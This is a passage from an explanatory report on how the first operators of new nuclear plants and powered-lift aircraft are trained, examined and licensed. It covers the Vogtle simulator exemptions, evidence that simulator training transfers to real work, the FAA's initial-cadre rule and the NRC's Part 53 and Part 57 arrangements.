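The company also could not complete one of the standard tests, recovery from a reactor trip, until it corrected the written procedure. A simulator can expose mistakes in a draft procedure, and sometimes in the plant's design, such as a component of the wrong size, but only where its model of the plant is right.

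The NRC accepted the 60 open discrepancies because the simulators could run thousands of different tests, and examiners could avoid any that a discrepancy would affect. This is reasonable for an examination, which needs only a sample of events, but less reassuring for training, because the events that a simulator gets wrong could still happen in the plant. Southern Nuclear assessed each discrepancy separately and concluded that none detracted from training, but it was judging the simulators against a plant that nobody had yet operated.

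The NRC approved the simulators in late March 2016. It also had to grant an exemption from the rule that each candidate make at least five significant changes in reactivity, either on the real plant or on a plant-referenced simulator that models the plant's latest load of fuel. Vogtle had no fuel yet, so the NRC accepted a model of the predicted first load, reasoning that designers had a good record of predicting how a core behaves. That record comes from earlier reactors, most of them water-cooled, so it is good evidence for the AP1000 but much weaker evidence for a reactor with an unfamiliar fuel or coolant.

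The first class passed in October 2016. By the time a third class had passed, Vogtle had 56 licensed operators and was still under construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Training milestones for new plant operators*. The interim approval was to end once Southern Nuclear had a plant-referenced simulator. In a review completed after June 2018, the staff reported that Southern Nuclear and Westinghouse had finished the work needed to settle the control room design. Later AP1000 owners could therefore buy a simulator of a finished control room, which Vogtle's first class did not have.

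The South Carolina project, V.C. Summer, had more trouble getting its simulator approved. It applied for interim approval in January 2015, the NRC suspended its review that July because of unresolved problems, and approval came only in July 2016. In May 2015, candidates at one of the AP1000 projects, almost certainly V.C. Summer, where the first examinations had been due that month, took the written examination without an approved simulator for the practical part. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Operator Licensing Program for the AP1000 Power Reactor* (2016) noted that these candidates might have to retake the written examination if too much time passed between the two parts. V.C. Summer's owners abandoned both reactors in 2017.

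The NRC staff concluded that a simulator may not need to be modeled on a finished control room. It should match the current design, and the owner should control later changes and train operators on them. The earlier candidates are examined, the more the plant can differ from what they learned. Unless the NRC changed its rule, all future owners of new plants would need the same exemption Vogtle received for an unloaded core, so the staff recommended a new category of simulator for reactors under construction.

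### How well simulator practice transfers

Simulator practice is useful only if it improves people's performance on the real system, an effect researchers call transfer. They often report transfer as an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means the average trained person scores higher than about 69 percent of the untrained group, and an effect size of 1 raises that to 84 percent.

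Medicine has the most evidence. In *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education*, Cook, Hatala and colleagues (2011) combined results from 609 studies with more than 35,000 trainees. Their comparisons with no training gave these averages:

| What the researchers measured | Effect size |
|---|---|
| How well trainees carried out a procedure in a test setting | 1.09 |
| How they behaved with real patients, apart from speed | 0.81 |
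| How the patients fared | 0.50 |

The benefit of simulator practice carries over to real work, but it is smaller there. Some of the decline is expected, because a patient's recovery depends on many things besides one person's skill. These figures compare simulator practice with no training, so they don't show that simulators are better than other ways of teaching.

Aviation is a closer comparison to operating a machine. *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness* (Hays, Jacobs and colleagues, 1992) analyzed 26 experiments, 19 on jets and seven on helicopters. Jet pilots who practiced in both a simulator and an aircraft generally did better than those who practiced only in the aircraft. Adding motion to the simulator made little difference for jets, so the most realistic simulator isn't always worth its price. There were too few helicopter experiments to support many conclusions.

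The transfer studies all come from mature systems. Doctors had treated real patients long before anyone simulated them, and the pilots went on to fly established types of aircraft. Nobody can run such an experiment for a first crew before startup, because the final test needs the real system. The Vogtle records come from a new system, but the examination results show only that candidates performed well on simulators like those they had practiced on. The transfer studies are still a good reason to train a first crew on simulators, but they are also a reason to worry about errors in the simulator, since people who carry correct habits to a real plant will probably carry wrong ones too.

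### Keeping skills during a long wait

First crews may have to wait years to use what they have learned. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was about 1.4 standard deviations, which means the average person performed worse than about 92 percent of trainees had at the end of training. People lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that depended on accuracy than on those that depended on speed.

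*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found much the same difference in 16 airline pilots tested in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practiced it. They had more trouble recognizing failed instruments and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The sample was small, but the result is worrying for reactor operators, whose work is mostly diagnosis.

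These results also come from established tasks and aircraft, so the figure of 1.4 should not be applied directly to Vogtle. Many of the experiments in the 1998 review used simple tasks. The participants also did not practice between training and testing, whereas operators waiting for a reactor to start can return to the simulator every few weeks.

The NRC normally wants candidates to take the written and practical examinations within 30 days of each other, partly so that their skills don't fade before the second. But NRC staff found that no rule required refresher training in the years between passing the examination and running the plant. Refresher training became mandatory only after the agency had found that the plant met its license conditions and could load fuel, so the requirement did not cover most of the first Vogtle class's wait.

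In its position paper, the Nuclear Energy Institute had proposed starting refresher training within 90 days of the written examination, and said that utilities already planned to begin early. The NRC staff recommended requiring it within three months of a plant's first licensing examination because they were concerned about design changes as well as forgetting. An operator who remembers a control's old position may reach for the wrong control instead of looking for the right one, so refresher courses at an unfinished plant have to correct old knowledge as well as preserve it.

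## Who teaches and supervises the first operators

Instructors normally hold the license or rating they prepare others to earn, but on a new system nobody holds it yet. So employers and regulators have usually turned to the designer's staff, who have at least tested the system or worked out how it should behave.

### A rating that only its holders can teach

Under the ordinary US rules, a commercial pilot of a powered-lift aircraft needs a category rating, which covers powered-lift in general, and a type rating for the particular model. The category rating requires 20 hours of flight training from an authorized instructor, who must already have powered-lift ratings. It also requires 50 hours as pilot in command, the person with final authority over a flight, which someone without the rating generally can't log. The rules therefore didn't provide for the first instructor, who would have had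 to train under someone already rated.

Military pilots only partly solved the problem of finding the first instructors. When the FAA published its new rule in November 2024, the only people with powered-lift ratings had earned them through military flying, according to the FAA's *Pilot Training and Certification for Powered-Lift Operations* (2024). They still needed a type rating before they could command a civilian model or teach in it, and no civilian model had an approved design.

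### From test pilot to flight school

The FAA broke the circle at the manufacturer. A test pilot at a company developing an air taxi could start the chain like this:

1. She already holds a commercial certificate for airplanes or helicopters, with an instrument rating. The FAA gives her a letter that lets her command the experimental aircraft without a powered-lift rating, and her hours on test flights count toward one.
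2. An instructor pilot at the same company, whose job is to develop the training course and train crews, teaches her the course and signs her logbook.
3. She passes a practical test and receives her ratings.
4. Once the FAA has approved the aircraft's design, she and her rated colleagues form the initial cadre, the first group allowed to teach others. They train instructors from flight schools, training centers and commercial operators.
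5. Those instructors go home and train other pilots, using a course that they helped to write and the FAA approved.

The FAA also calls the instructors in the last step the "initial cadre." FAA's *Powered Lift Part 194 SFAR Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that the rule does not let scheduled airlines use powered-lift, so the commercial operators are mainly charter, commuter and air-tour companies.

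The instructor pilot in the second step has no powered-lift rating when he begins teaching. The FAA lets him meet the requirement for 20 hours of training by giving that training to someone else, and a manager at his company certifies that he gave it. He also needs three hours of preparation for his own test, and another of the company's instructor pilots can provide them. This is probably the best arrangement available, since he has flown the prototype and helped to write the course, and he must still pass the test. But he could teach for all 20 hours without anyone correcting his own mistakes.

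The FAA's test pilots and inspectors can also earn their ratings by taking the manufacturer's course from its instructors, so they may learn to fly a new aircraft from the company whose work they are checking.

### The hours

The FAA kept most of the ordinary requirements for a commercial powered-lift rating and relaxed those that the first pilots could not meet:

| Requirement | Ordinary rule | Alternative under the 2024 rule |
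|---|---|---|
| Pilot in command of a powered-lift | 50 hours | 35 hours, including up to 15 in an advanced simulator |
| All flight time in powered-lift | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Flight training | 20 hours from an authorized instructor | 20 hours, which the manufacturer's instructor pilots may give to the first pilots and instructors |
| Flying alone or performing the commander's duties | 10 hours | 10 hours |
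| Cross-country training | Two flights, each reaching more than 100 nautical miles from the start | Two flights, each reaching more than 50, and a third with landings at three points |
| Long cross-country flight | One flight of at least 300 nautical miles | Two flights, each with a leg of at least 50 |
| Night flying | 5 hours, with 10 takeoffs and landings | The same |

The FAA shortened the distances because many of the new aircraft cannot fly that far. It had first proposed to keep the 50 hours in command and allow 15 of them in a simulator, which left 35 in a real aircraft, but the final rule leaves 20. A flight school instructor can log up to 25 of the 35 hours while flying with a manufacturer's instructor on board, and must fly the last 10 alone or in the commander's role with an instructor watching.

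These alternatives last for ten years, so they should expire in early 2035. The FAA intends to use that time to collect data before it writes permanent rules.

### The dispute over hours and simulators

The June 2023 proposal alarmed manufacturers because it required so much flying in the real aircraft. Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation had designed their air taxis with one pilot seat and no place for an instructor, according to The Air Current's *Newly proposed FAA rules could create eVTOL pilot training hurdle* (2023). They had assumed the aircraft would be easy to fly and that simulators could prepare pilots to fly alone. Until 2022 the FAA had also planned to approve winged air taxis as small airplanes, which would have avoided the separate category.

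Six associations representing manufacturers, operators, pilots and others filed joint comments, AOPA/GAMA/HAI/NATA/NBAA/VFS (2023). They wanted the FAA to drop the category rating and require only a type rating, as international standards allowed during a transition period. They made several arguments:

- An experienced airplane or helicopter pilot already has most of the necessary skills. Pilots commonly earn type ratings for other aircraft entirely in simulators, where they can practice fires and engine failures that would be too dangerous in flight.
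- The FAA had assumed that companies with single-seat designs would build a second version with two sets of controls. The associations called this assumption wrong and said that the FAA had left out the cost.
- Powered-lift designs differ so much that time in one may teach a pilot little about another. Some have simpler controls than a helicopter, and habits from a different layout could do harm.
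- Manufacturers would become a bottleneck. A training center needs seven to nine instructors for each simulator, every one of the first instructors would have to train at the manufacturer, and other employers often hire instructors away.

The FAA made concessions on the hours and on single-seat aircraft, but it kept the category rating and added a type rating for every model. In the final rule, the FAA reasoned that the public expects a commercial pilot to have experience in the kind of aircraft that carries paying passengers. It also kept the requirement that the first outside instructors train with the manufacturer, which knows the aircraft best.

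The associations' case for simulators was weaker for the first pilots than for later ones. The FAA had not approved any powered-lift simulator when it wrote the final rule. The associations themselves said that the mathematical model and flight data for a new aircraft's simulator are usually incomplete when the first instructors need to train, and they asked for interim approval. Those instructors, who would pass their habits on to everyone else, would then learn on the least accurate version of the simulator. The associations' argument about the diversity of designs was stronger. Hours in a different powered-lift aircraft might satisfy the category rating without preparing a pilot for the one she will fly, although the type rating provides much of that preparation.

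### Training for an aircraft with one seat

The FAA eventually allowed three ways to train on an aircraft with one set of controls. The student and instructor can share a control that both can reach, so that the instructor can take over at once. A company can ask for permission to use some future technology. Or the student can do all the flight training in a simulator and then take over the real aircraft in stages:

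1. A ground course, ending in a written or oral check.
2. At least 20 hours in a simulator for the category rating and 15 for the instrument rating, ending in a check there.
3. A familiarity flight, in which an instructor flies every required maneuver while the student watches the controls and instruments.
4. A demonstration flight, in which the student flies every maneuver while the instructor watches. The student must finish both flights within 90 days of the simulator check.
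5. Twenty hours of flying alone within the next 90 days.
6. A practical test, with the instrument tasks in a simulator.
7. Ten hours of flying under the eye of a fully rated pilot, including a cross-country flight on instrument procedures. Until then, the new pilot cannot carry passengers or paid cargo.

A student who misses the first deadline must show competence in the simulator again before another demonstration flight. A student who misses the second must repeat both the simulator assessment and the flight.

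The demonstration flight is the riskiest of these stages because the student is handling the real aircraft for the first time and the instructor can talk but can't take the controls. If the simulator taught the wrong response to a gust near the ground, the mistake would show up on this flight. The FAA doubled the usual ten hours of solo flying to make up for the lack of training in the air. Solo hours build confidence, but the ten observed hours at the end may be more useful because someone is there to notice bad habits.

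In FlightGlobal's *Joby’s first CAE simulators critical for pilot training, commercial plans*, Joby's president of operations, Bonny Simi, said in early 2026 that instruction for its aircraft "all has to happen in the simulator". She expected licensed commercial pilots to need about 25 hours there before flying alone. That matches the FAA's minimums of 20 and 15 hours if ten hours of instrument training count toward both. Joby had just received its first simulator. The second, the moving type that the FAA requires for single-control aircraft, was due in the second half of the year. Together they could train about 250 pilots a year, but Joby has signaled plans to build 500 aircraft a year. That would be one new pilot for every two new aircraft, so the associations were right to worry about capacity.

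### How far the chain had got by late 2026

In April 2025, "few to no" civilian pilots held a powered-lift rating, according to the FAA's *Implementation of Powered-Lift* (2025). The agency was publishing its guidance in stages, starting with the documents people needed to qualify as pilots and begin flying.

Instructors from schools and operators must train in an aircraft whose design the FAA has approved. AIN reported that no electric air taxi had that approval by December 2026, so no outside instructor could yet have completed this training in one. In mid-2026, Joby still had work to do before it could begin the flight tests that count toward approval, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*. The associations had expected commercial flights as early as 2025 and feared that the pilot rule would delay them. The aircraft themselves have been late,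 so nobody knows whether the rule would have caused a delay.

### Vendor-certified instructors at reactors

New reactors have a similar chain. It starts before anyone has a license, when the vendor certifies people to test the simulator. The first candidates who pass their examination on that simulator can later test it themselves and teach as license holders.

Aviation's version is stronger. A test pilot has flown the real aircraft before she teaches anyone outside the company, while a reactor vendor's instructors may have seen the plant only as drawings and a computer model. She has also passed a practical test, whereas the NRC does not certify the vendor's instructors. But a reactor's first operators take a government examination no matter who taught them, so a poor instructor is more likely to produce failed candidates than an unchecked crew. The examination can still miss an error that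 the simulator and the instructor share, because candidates take the practical part on that simulator.

A utility can reduce its dependence on the vendor by having its own people certified as instructors early, and some of them can later train as senior reactor operators. An instructor who will join a crew has a strong reason to teach the course well, but the utility then has to replace that instructor at a time when it needs teachers.

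### Who is in charge on the first day

Even after passing its examination, the first crew has never run the plant. During startup at Hallam, the power company's crew operated the plant, but a shift leader from the builder, Atomics International, could overrule them. Atomics International also had enough licensed people to do much of the work itself.

This arrangement gives the final decision to the person most likely to recognize a fault in the design. But a supervisor who expects to be overruled may wait for instructions, and two people giving orders in an emergency can be worse than one inexperienced person. Everyone on the shift has to know beforehand whose decision is final, and the builder has to give up that authority after a set date or test result. Otherwise, the owner's crew may first make decisions alone on the day the builder's staff leave.

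The *Savannah* at first carried a deliberately oversized crew. Extra people can learn by watching, relieve a struggling colleague, and help the owner find out how many people the work takes. They also make the ship expensive to run and can hide a problem. If a fifth person is always free to answer the alarms, nobody learns that a watch of four is too small until that person leaves.

Airlines use a lighter form of supervision called supervised line flying, in which a newly qualified pilot commands ordinary flights while a check pilot observes from a forward seat. The six associations suggested it for powered-lift because the new pilot is already qualified, so the aircraft does not need a second set of controls. The FAA's ten observed hours are similar. The observer must have full ratings for the aircraft, so the first observers on a new model will probably be the manufacturer's pilots too.

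The FAA is also letting companies fly real routes before it approves their aircraft. It chose eight projects in March 2026, and they now span 28 states. In the first missions, in July, two electric airplanes carried a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. Those airplanes use runways, so the flights gave nobody practice with powered-lift aircraft. But by starting with freight, the program gives companies experience with weather, schedules and airports without putting passengers at risk.

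### Raising a reactor's power in steps

A reactor lends itself to a gradual handover because the crew can hold it at a low power for as long as they like. The usual sequence at a US water-cooled plant is roughly this:

| Stage | What the crew does for the first time | What they must show before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading | Handles nuclear fuel and watches the neutron counters | The counters work and the core stays safely below critical |
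| First criticality | Starts a chain reaction | The reactor becomes critical close to the predicted rod position |
| Low-power tests, up to about 5 percent | Controls reactivity with very little heat | The rods and temperature affect the reaction as the designers predicted |
| Holds at about 25, 50 and 75 percent | Makes steam and electricity, and deals with deliberate disturbances | Power readings agree with the heat produced, and the plant settles as expected |
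| Full power | Runs the plant as its owner intends | The plant runs steadily and can shut down safely from full power |

As the crew brings a reactor to criticality for the first time, they can check the designers' prediction of where it will become critical before relying on it. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. While *k* is below 1, a neutron source in the core produces a steady count rate proportional to 1/(1 − *k*). Moving from *k* = 0.90 to 0.95 halves the distance to critical and doubles the count rate, and moving to 0.975 doubles it again. After each small withdrawal of the rods, the crew plots one divided by the count rate. The points fall toward zero, and extending the line to zero forecasts where the reactor will become critical. If the forecast drifts away from the designers' prediction, the crew stops and finds out why.

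The steps protect people only if someone is willing to stop. At Vogtle unit 3, about nine and a half months passed between the start of fuel loading and commercial service at the end of July 2023. Each day of delay at such a plant costs its owner money, so it helps to write down the acceptable results before the tests begin, when nobody knows which result would be inconvenient.

The steps also test the plant more thoroughly than they test the crew. A reactor may settle after a disturbance because its automatic controls worked, even though the operators misread what was happening. To judge whether the crew is ready, the owner has to record what the operators expected and did at each step, as well as what the plant did.

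### When the designer is the teacher

A designer's staff know a new system best, but they may share the designer's mistakes and pass them on, as happened with Babcock and Wilcox's simulator before Three Mile Island. The problem gets worse because each generation of instructors learns from the one before. Suppose an instructor has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous error in a procedure. If three instructors judge the procedure independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or about 3 percent. If two of them learned the procedure from the third and trust his judgment, the chance is still about 30 percent. Certifying more instructors from the same course therefore makes it possible to train more operators but does little to catch such errors.

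The designer also benefits from a short course and a good result. Customers prefer aircraft that need less training, as Boeing's did with the 737 MAX. Even if everyone is honest, a company that has told investors its aircraft is easy to fly will tend to see a student's difficulty as the student's fault.

An outside test is the most obvious safeguard. According to eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, when pilots earn powered-lift ratings through a charter operator's checks, an FAA inspector or another approved examiner must give those checks. A candidate who fails needs more training and an instructor's written endorsement before trying again. But the FAA's list of possible examiners for powered-lift includes operators' check pilots and flight schools' chief instructors, and both may have learned the aircraft from its manufacturer. These examiners are only partly independent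 of the candidate's result and hardly independent of the course.

The FAA also limits what a manufacturer or an instructor can leave out. The Flight Standardization Board, a panel of FAA specialists, identifies the features of each aircraft model that need special training. Examiners can't drop a standard maneuver because students find it hard, but if an aircraft can't perform one, the FAA may let them skip it and list the exception in their letters of authority.

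That protection depends on how well the board's members know the aircraft. The associations complained that the category rating could require each member to fly it for 50 hours or more, which would take several months instead of a few weeks. The delay is a real drawback, especially with several new designs arriving together. But the additional hours would give FAA staff more chances to find something that the manufacturer overlooked or chose not to mention.

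Experience with other systems also helps. A former military powered-lift pilot or a helicopter instructor can take the manufacturer's course and question its assumptions. This works best if the operator asks for objections in writing and sends them to someone outside the manufacturer's training department, since a student who needs an instructor's signature has good reason to keep quiet.

The ten-year limit is also a safeguard, because the FAA will have to look at the results before making the arrangement permanent. The associations wanted a shorter period or a review every two or three years. With no air taxi yet in service, the FAA would have had very little to examine in an early review.

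## Examinations, certificates and licenses

The Atomic Energy Commission did not want to license reactor operators. In May 1954, while Congress was drafting the Atomic Energy Act, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, argued that plant owners should train and monitor their own staff. Senator John Bricker replied that pulling the wrong lever might concern the public as well as the company, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of operator licensing. Congress sided with Bricker and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for licensing operators.

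Under its 1955 rule, the Commission had only a small role in licensing operators. A candidate had to pass a test and a medical examination, and the plant's owner did nearly everything else. Harold Price, who directed the regulatory staff, took the idea from pilot licensing, in which the government examined a pilot's competence and health and left the employer to judge whether the pilot was reliable and trustworthy.

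It makes sense for government examiners and plant managers to share the job of assessing operators. An examiner who meets a candidate for a day can test whether she understands the control rods, but not whether she will stay awake on night shifts. A manager who works with her for a year can judge both, if he pays attention. In March 1987 the NRC shut down a reactor at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, after discovering that operators and shift supervisors routinely slept on duty. Over at least five months, they had also played video games and held rubber band fights. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's inspection body, had noticed in 1984 that the plant's managers were unwilling to enforce standards. The operators had passed the government's examination, but it tested knowledge and skill and could not have revealed these problems.

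The 1955 rule also let operators renew their licenses every two years without another test if they had worked safely. This exemption became harder to defend as plants grew larger and ran longer without stopping, because operators had fewer chances to practice startups. From 1973 they had to complete a refresher program or take the examination again.

### The examination today

A candidate at an established US reactor takes a written paper and an operating test, which combines a walk-through with simulator scenarios.

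| Part | What the candidate does | What the examiner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Written paper | Answers multiple-choice questions on reactor physics, the plant's systems and its procedures | What the candidate knows |
| Walk-through | Performs or talks through single tasks, some of them beside the equipment | Whether the candidate can find the equipment and follow a procedure |
| Simulator scenarios | Runs the simulated plant with colleagues while faults occur | Whether the candidate can diagnose, act and communicate under pressure |

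Examiners sample both the questions and the tasks from the knowledge and abilities catalog.

Before simulators, examiners could watch candidates start a real reactor but could only discuss emergencies with them. Collins (1974), in *Reactor Operator Training Programs Utilizing Nuclear Power Plant Simulators*, described how the Atomic Energy Commission began testing two candidates at a time on a simulator. One started the reactor while the examiner questioned the other about the rest of the panels, then they swapped. Then the examiner caused faults, such as a drifting control rod, or telephoned to report an incident elsewhere in the plant. A reactor operator had to notice unexpected behavior and tell the supervisor, and a senior operator had to know what to do next.

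Of the first 30 candidates for operator, five failed the operating test. Of 69 candidates for senior operator, 14 failed, though seven of those did well enough to pass as operators. Some did not know the procedures or could not explain what a meter showed, and some froze in an emergency. A written exam would be a poor way to detect this freezing. The failure rates also show how demanding the test was, unlike Vogtle's count of 56 licensed operators, which leaves out anyone who failed.

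After Three Mile Island, the NRC raised the passing mark on the written examination from 70 percent to 80 percent overall, with at least 70 percent in each section. The section minimum matters because, without it, a candidate who scored 94 percent in six of seven equal sections could score zero in the seventh, perhaps the one on emergency systems, and still pass with an average just over 80 percent.

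Candidates used to take a separate test of generic fundamentals, the physics and engineering common to all reactors of a type. The NRC has since moved this material into the written examination for each plant, according to its *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). The change removes one examination, but it could let candidates make up for weak physics with good knowledge of the plant unless the fundamentals keep a separate minimum mark. The NRC has also tied the grading of each mistake in the operating test more closely to its importance to safety.

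### How much a sampled test can miss

An examination is valid if it measures what the job requires. It is reliable if the same candidate would get the same result from a different paper or a different examiner. A driving test held entirely in an empty parking lot could be very reliable, since examiners would agree about who hit the cones, but it would not be very valid because it wouldn't test driving in traffic.

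Sampling limits reliability. Suppose a paper has 75 questions, chosen at random from the catalog, and a candidate needs 60 right answers, or 80 percent. If the candidate knows a share *p* of the catalog and never guesses, the number of right answers averages 75*p*, with a standard deviation of √(75*p*(1 − *p*)). The chance of passing is then roughly as follows:

| Share of the catalog the candidate knows | Average right answers | Chance of passing |
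|---|---|---|
| 70% | 52.5 | 4% |
| 75% | 56.3 | 19% |
| 80% | 60 | 57% |
| 85% | 63.8 | 91% |
| 90% | 67.5 | More than 99% |

The written exam separates strong candidates from weak ones well but is unreliable near the passing mark. Guessing makes this worse. With four choices per question, a candidate who knows 75 percent of the catalog and guesses the rest would pass about two times in three.

A good score is also weak evidence about any particular gap in a candidate's knowledge. Suppose the catalog has 1,500 entries and the candidate is dangerously wrong about five of them. If each entry has a 1-in-20 chance of appearing on the paper, the chance that none of the five appears is about 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. Even if one appears, the candidate loses only one mark. Examiners can improve the odds of catching such errors by choosing important entries more often, but only to the extent that the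 importance ratings are reliable.

The first crews of a new system tend to share their instructors' mistakes, so giving thirty of them the same exam is hardly more likely to reveal such a mistake than giving it to one.

Simulator scenarios resemble the job much more closely than multiple-choice questions do, but a candidate sees only a few of them, so luck plays a larger part in whether they expose a weakness. This is a good reason to use both kinds of test.

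### Earning a license before the plant runs

A first crew has to pass its examination for a cold license at a plant that nobody has finished building. In the 1970s, training for a candidate with no nuclear experience usually began two years before fuel load. Denton set out the minimum program:

| Phase | Content | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Basic courses | Physics, chemistry and radiation protection, then two weeks at a small reactor, including ten startups | 12 weeks |
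| Design lectures | The features of the candidate's own plant | 6 weeks |
| Observation and simulator | Watching a working plant, then practicing on a similar plant's simulator | 4 months |
| On-site work | Writing procedures, checking construction, testing equipment | About a year, and at least 6 months |

This adds up to about 20 months, which left little time for anyone who needed tutoring or a second attempt.

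The owner and the NRC then have to agree on what the examination will contain. According to the NRC's answers on new reactors, an owner who wants to depart from the standard format must propose the types of question, the number of questions and the passing mark, and explain why the result would be valid, reliable and fair. This is hard to do well because setting a passing mark means judging how much an operator must know to run the plant safely, and nobody has yet run it.

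Another difficulty is that a new plant's procedures are still drafts, and some may not exist. Collins reported that in the first simulator examinations, some of the simulated accidents had no written procedures, so examiners relied on their own knowledge of good operating technique. When they were unsure whether a candidate had acted correctly, they consulted the plant's management before deciding. The candidate's employer therefore helped decide some results, although it was probably the only party that could explain how the plant was supposed to work.

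Federal rules require the operating test to include a walk-through of the plant, which may be impossible if the equipment is not yet installed. By June 2023 the NRC staff had asked the Commission to propose a rule permitting alternatives during construction. An examiner could, for example, have a candidate trace the steps on drawings, photographs or a mock-up. This would test whether the candidate knows which valve to close, but not whether she can find it in a dark corridor or reach the handle. The same proposal would have allowed the NRC to waive some examinations at sites with several units of one design.

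In a position paper that NRC staff commented on, the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed extending the usual limit between the written examination and the operating test from 30 days to 24 months. It also proposed that candidates at all plants of one design take the same written examination on the same day.

The NRC staff were concerned that both changes would make the examination less valid. The institute replied that there was no evidence for this, and that the FAA lets pilots wait up to two years between their written and practical tests. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because few people have studied the question. Student pilots also usually fly during the interval, while an operator at an unfinished plant may get little practice. The advantages of a common paper are clearer, since examiners could put more work into one paper than into each of several. However, a single leak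 could then compromise the examination at every plant.

Another proposal in the comments was a license valid only up to 5 percent power. The operators would load the fuel and start the reactor, then take a comprehensive examination before raising the power further. The institute set this aside because it wanted to avoid a rule change. The proposal seems worth reconsidering, because a reactor that has run only at very low power produces little decay heat, and candidates could be examined on a plant they had actually run. The drawback is that the owner would have a finished reactor nearly idle during the examination and would badly want its staff to pass.

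### A license that needs a working control room

Operators who pass early must also keep their licenses active by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. A shift counts only if the operator fills a position that requires a license under the plant's technical specifications, which are its legally binding operating limits.

The licensed operators at the unfinished plant that NRC staff described in 2026 could not meet this rule. Restoring power to the control room might not have been enough, because a plant's technical specifications may not be in effect until it is ready for fuel, and until then no position in the control room legally requires a license.

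Letting a license become inactive and restoring it later doesn't help a first crew much. Restoring it normally requires working at least 40 hours on shift under a colleague with an active license, and a first crew may have no such colleague.

The NRC suggests that operators work the controls during tests before fuel load. This would give them useful practice, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that counts only work in positions named in the technical specifications. An owner that relied on the suggestion would want the NRC's agreement in writing.

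The NRC could also delay issuing the license until shortly before fuel load. Candidates would pass the examination, keep up their training and receive the license when they had a control room to work in. This would avoid the legal problem, but the owner would still have to keep them from forgetting what they learned.

The older rule was better suited to a first crew. In 1979, an operator who had been away for four months had to show the NRC that he still understood the plant before returning. He could show this without a working control room. The newer rule counts shifts, which is easier for an inspector to check but measures attendance more than skill. An operator can satisfy it with five quiet nights on shift but not with a month of hard practice on a simulator.

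### Operators without individual licenses

Part 53, the NRC's new rules for advanced reactors, took effect on April 29, 2026 (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2026). It removes the individual license for operators at what it calls "self-reliant-mitigation facilities," which Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes as plants whose core safety functions do not rely on people. A design might qualify if, for example, its reactor shuts itself down when it overheats and loses its decay heat through the vessel walls.

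The people who run such a plant are called "generally licensed reactor operators." The rule licenses them as a group, and the plant's owner decides who belongs to the group by training and examining them. Forklift drivers in American warehouses work under a similar arrangement. The employer must train and evaluate each driver, and no government agency issues a license.

eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* gives the new requirements. They compare with individual licensing as follows:

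| Question | Individually licensed operator | Generally licensed operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission? | The NRC, to each person | The NRC, through a general rule |
| How does the owner plan the training? | By the systems approach to training | By the systems approach, in a program the NRC approves before use |
| Who writes the first examination? | The owner or the NRC, to the NRC's standards | The owner, under a program the NRC approves |
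| Who gives the operating test? | NRC examiners | The owner |
| What does it cover? | A representative sample of the catalog | A representative sample of the knowledge, skills and abilities for the job |
| Who sets the passing standard? | The NRC | The owner, with the NRC's approval |
| Who can waive an examination? | The NRC, case by case, for extensive experience at a comparable plant | The owner, as its approved program allows |
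| Which fuel must the simulator model? | The latest load, so a plant with no fuel has needed an exemption | The latest load, or the planned first load at a plant with no fuel |
| Who runs refresher examinations? | The owner | The owner, at an interval set in its program |
| How does the operator stay current? | A fixed number of shifts each quarter | The owner's own proficiency program |
| When does the permission expire? | After six years, unless renewed | No individual license to renew |

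The change is smaller than it seems from the names. Owners of ordinary reactors can already set and grade the written examination, and they have run the refresher examinations since 1994. The main difference is that no government examiner has to watch new operators at the controls and decide whether they pass. Operators who fail a refresher examination must still stop work until they have retrained and passed.

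Part 53 also removes two of the obstacles that first crews have faced. Candidates can practice on a model of the planned first load of fuel without the exemption that Vogtle needed. The owner designs the proficiency program and can therefore count simulator sessions or equipment tests in place of shifts in a control room that has no power. The program must include a way for operators to regain proficiency.

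The waiver is more worrying because it lets the owner skip part or all of an examination if its approved program permits this. An NRC reviewer therefore has to imagine, years in advance, how an owner short of operators and late in loading fuel might use the waiver.

The arrangement depends mostly on whether the plant can protect itself. The designers' claim that it can is a prediction, like the claims about a new plant's simulator. If they are right, a poorly prepared operator may cost the owner money without endangering anyone. If they are wrong, operators will have to protect the plant in the situation their examination covered least. Operators can also do harm at a plant that does not need their help. The crew at Three Mile Island made the accident there much worse by overriding pumps that had started automatically. An examination for such a plant should therefore test whether operators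 know when to leave the automatic systems alone.

### Proposals for microreactors and operator licenses

The NRC wants to extend this arrangement to very small reactors, under a separate set of rules called Part 57. It announced the proposal on April 24, 2026 (Acharya, *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*, 2026), and published it a week later as *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (NRC, 2026). Comments were due by June 15.

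To qualify, a reactor could contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. Its designer would also have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, about what an average American receives from natural background sources in three years.

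The table of contents for the Part 57 proposal in the Federal Register lists generally licensed operators, with separate licensing for "operator-dependent facilities." Power Magazine reported that Part 57 could also allow reactors to run remotely or autonomously and let a single licensed operator oversee a whole fleet.

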